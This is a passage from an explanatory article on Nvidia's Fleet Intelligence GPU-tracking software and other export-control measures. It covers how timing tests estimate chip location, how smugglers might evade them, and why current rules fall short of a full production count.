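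The timing test also helps detect a dummy that forwards messages to a real processor elsewhere. Forwarding from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, adds at least 37 milliseconds. But the timed reply must carry the chip's own signature, or a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer the test while the processor sat in Shanghai. A thief who extracted the chip's private key could still cheat this way. The test is also less useful near a border, because a few milliseconds of delay cannot distinguish a chip in Hong Kong from one in Shenzhen.

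Nvidia did not explain exactly how it would determine location for official audits when it announced its new requirement, according to TecnoAndroid. It is therefore hard to say how well the system would resist such tricks.

### Who has to use it

At first, neither governments nor chip makers required monitoring. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

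By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly begun requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its processors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user of the software. It also reports that Nvidia dropped half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers that customers outside China must account for at least 51% of the computing they sell. These last two steps concern who buys and uses the chips, which the software cannot establish.

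On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for companies that refuse.

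The enrolled processors equal only about 2.5% of the nearly four million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia is estimated to have shipped in 2023 alone.

### What the software cannot see

A processor sends nothing while it is switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggler has no reason to install the program. The new requirement also does not apply to a university or manufacturer that buys its own servers, unless Nvidia extends it.

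Missing reports can still be useful if Nvidia knows which processors to expect. Suppose it sells 5,000 to a neocloud and 4,800 enrol. An inspector can ask to see the other 200 by ID and check whether they are spares, failures or missing. If an enrolled processor stops reporting, its last report gives the inspector a date and a place to start. Nvidia needs complete delivery records for this, which it may not have when a server maker sells the finished machines.

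The software could expose an extra unit if somebody installed it on one, because Nvidia would see a processor whose identity was missing from its sales records or appeared in two places. A factory's secret customers would therefore presumably avoid installing the software.

### How far the measures are from a production count

The table shows what each measure can establish.

| Measure | Quantity | Type | Identity | Location | Buyer |
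|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry attestation | No | Yes, from die area and process | No | No | No |
| Foundry's quarterly report | Units sold, without an outside check | Product name | No | No | Designer only |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Cap based on sales | Outside review | No | Destination of sale | Vetted customers |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Computing power, not chips | No | No | Licences for some countries | Data centre's customers |
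| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Only where inspectors take an inventory | No | Depends on the mechanism | Yes | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Enrolled units only | Yes, where the chip attests | Yes, on newer chips | Estimated | No |

Investigators could learn a good deal from these measures about a processor that somebody has already found, but the measures would do little to reveal the 12,000 hidden dies. The foundry's attestation would be correct, because the hidden dies have as many transistors as the others. The hidden dies would not appear in the foundry's reports, and their eventual owner would not enrol them.

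The quarterly report would be the easiest measure to improve. The bureau could extend it to approved designers and ask for wafers started, dies rejected and a commitment to every chip ID. Even then the foundry would be reporting its own output, so someone would still have to inspect the rejects and compare the figures with memory deliveries.

The records an inspector would need are spread across several organisations. The foundry has the wafer records and chip IDs, and the OSAT has the packaging results. Nvidia has its sales records and the data in its cloud service, while server makers and data centres know where many of the machines went. The Commerce Department receives selected reports and can ask for more. No measure in the table requires anyone to combine these records into one list, although a computer could easily match the chip IDs.

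China objects to tracking on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI processor designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia says its processors contain no remote off switch or built-in tracker, and it has made the Fleet Intelligence program open source so that customers can examine it. This may reassure customers about the program, but the data still goes to an American company, and American officials could ask the company for it. China would have little reason to accept the same arrangement under a treaty, or to believe a count that it could not check for itself.
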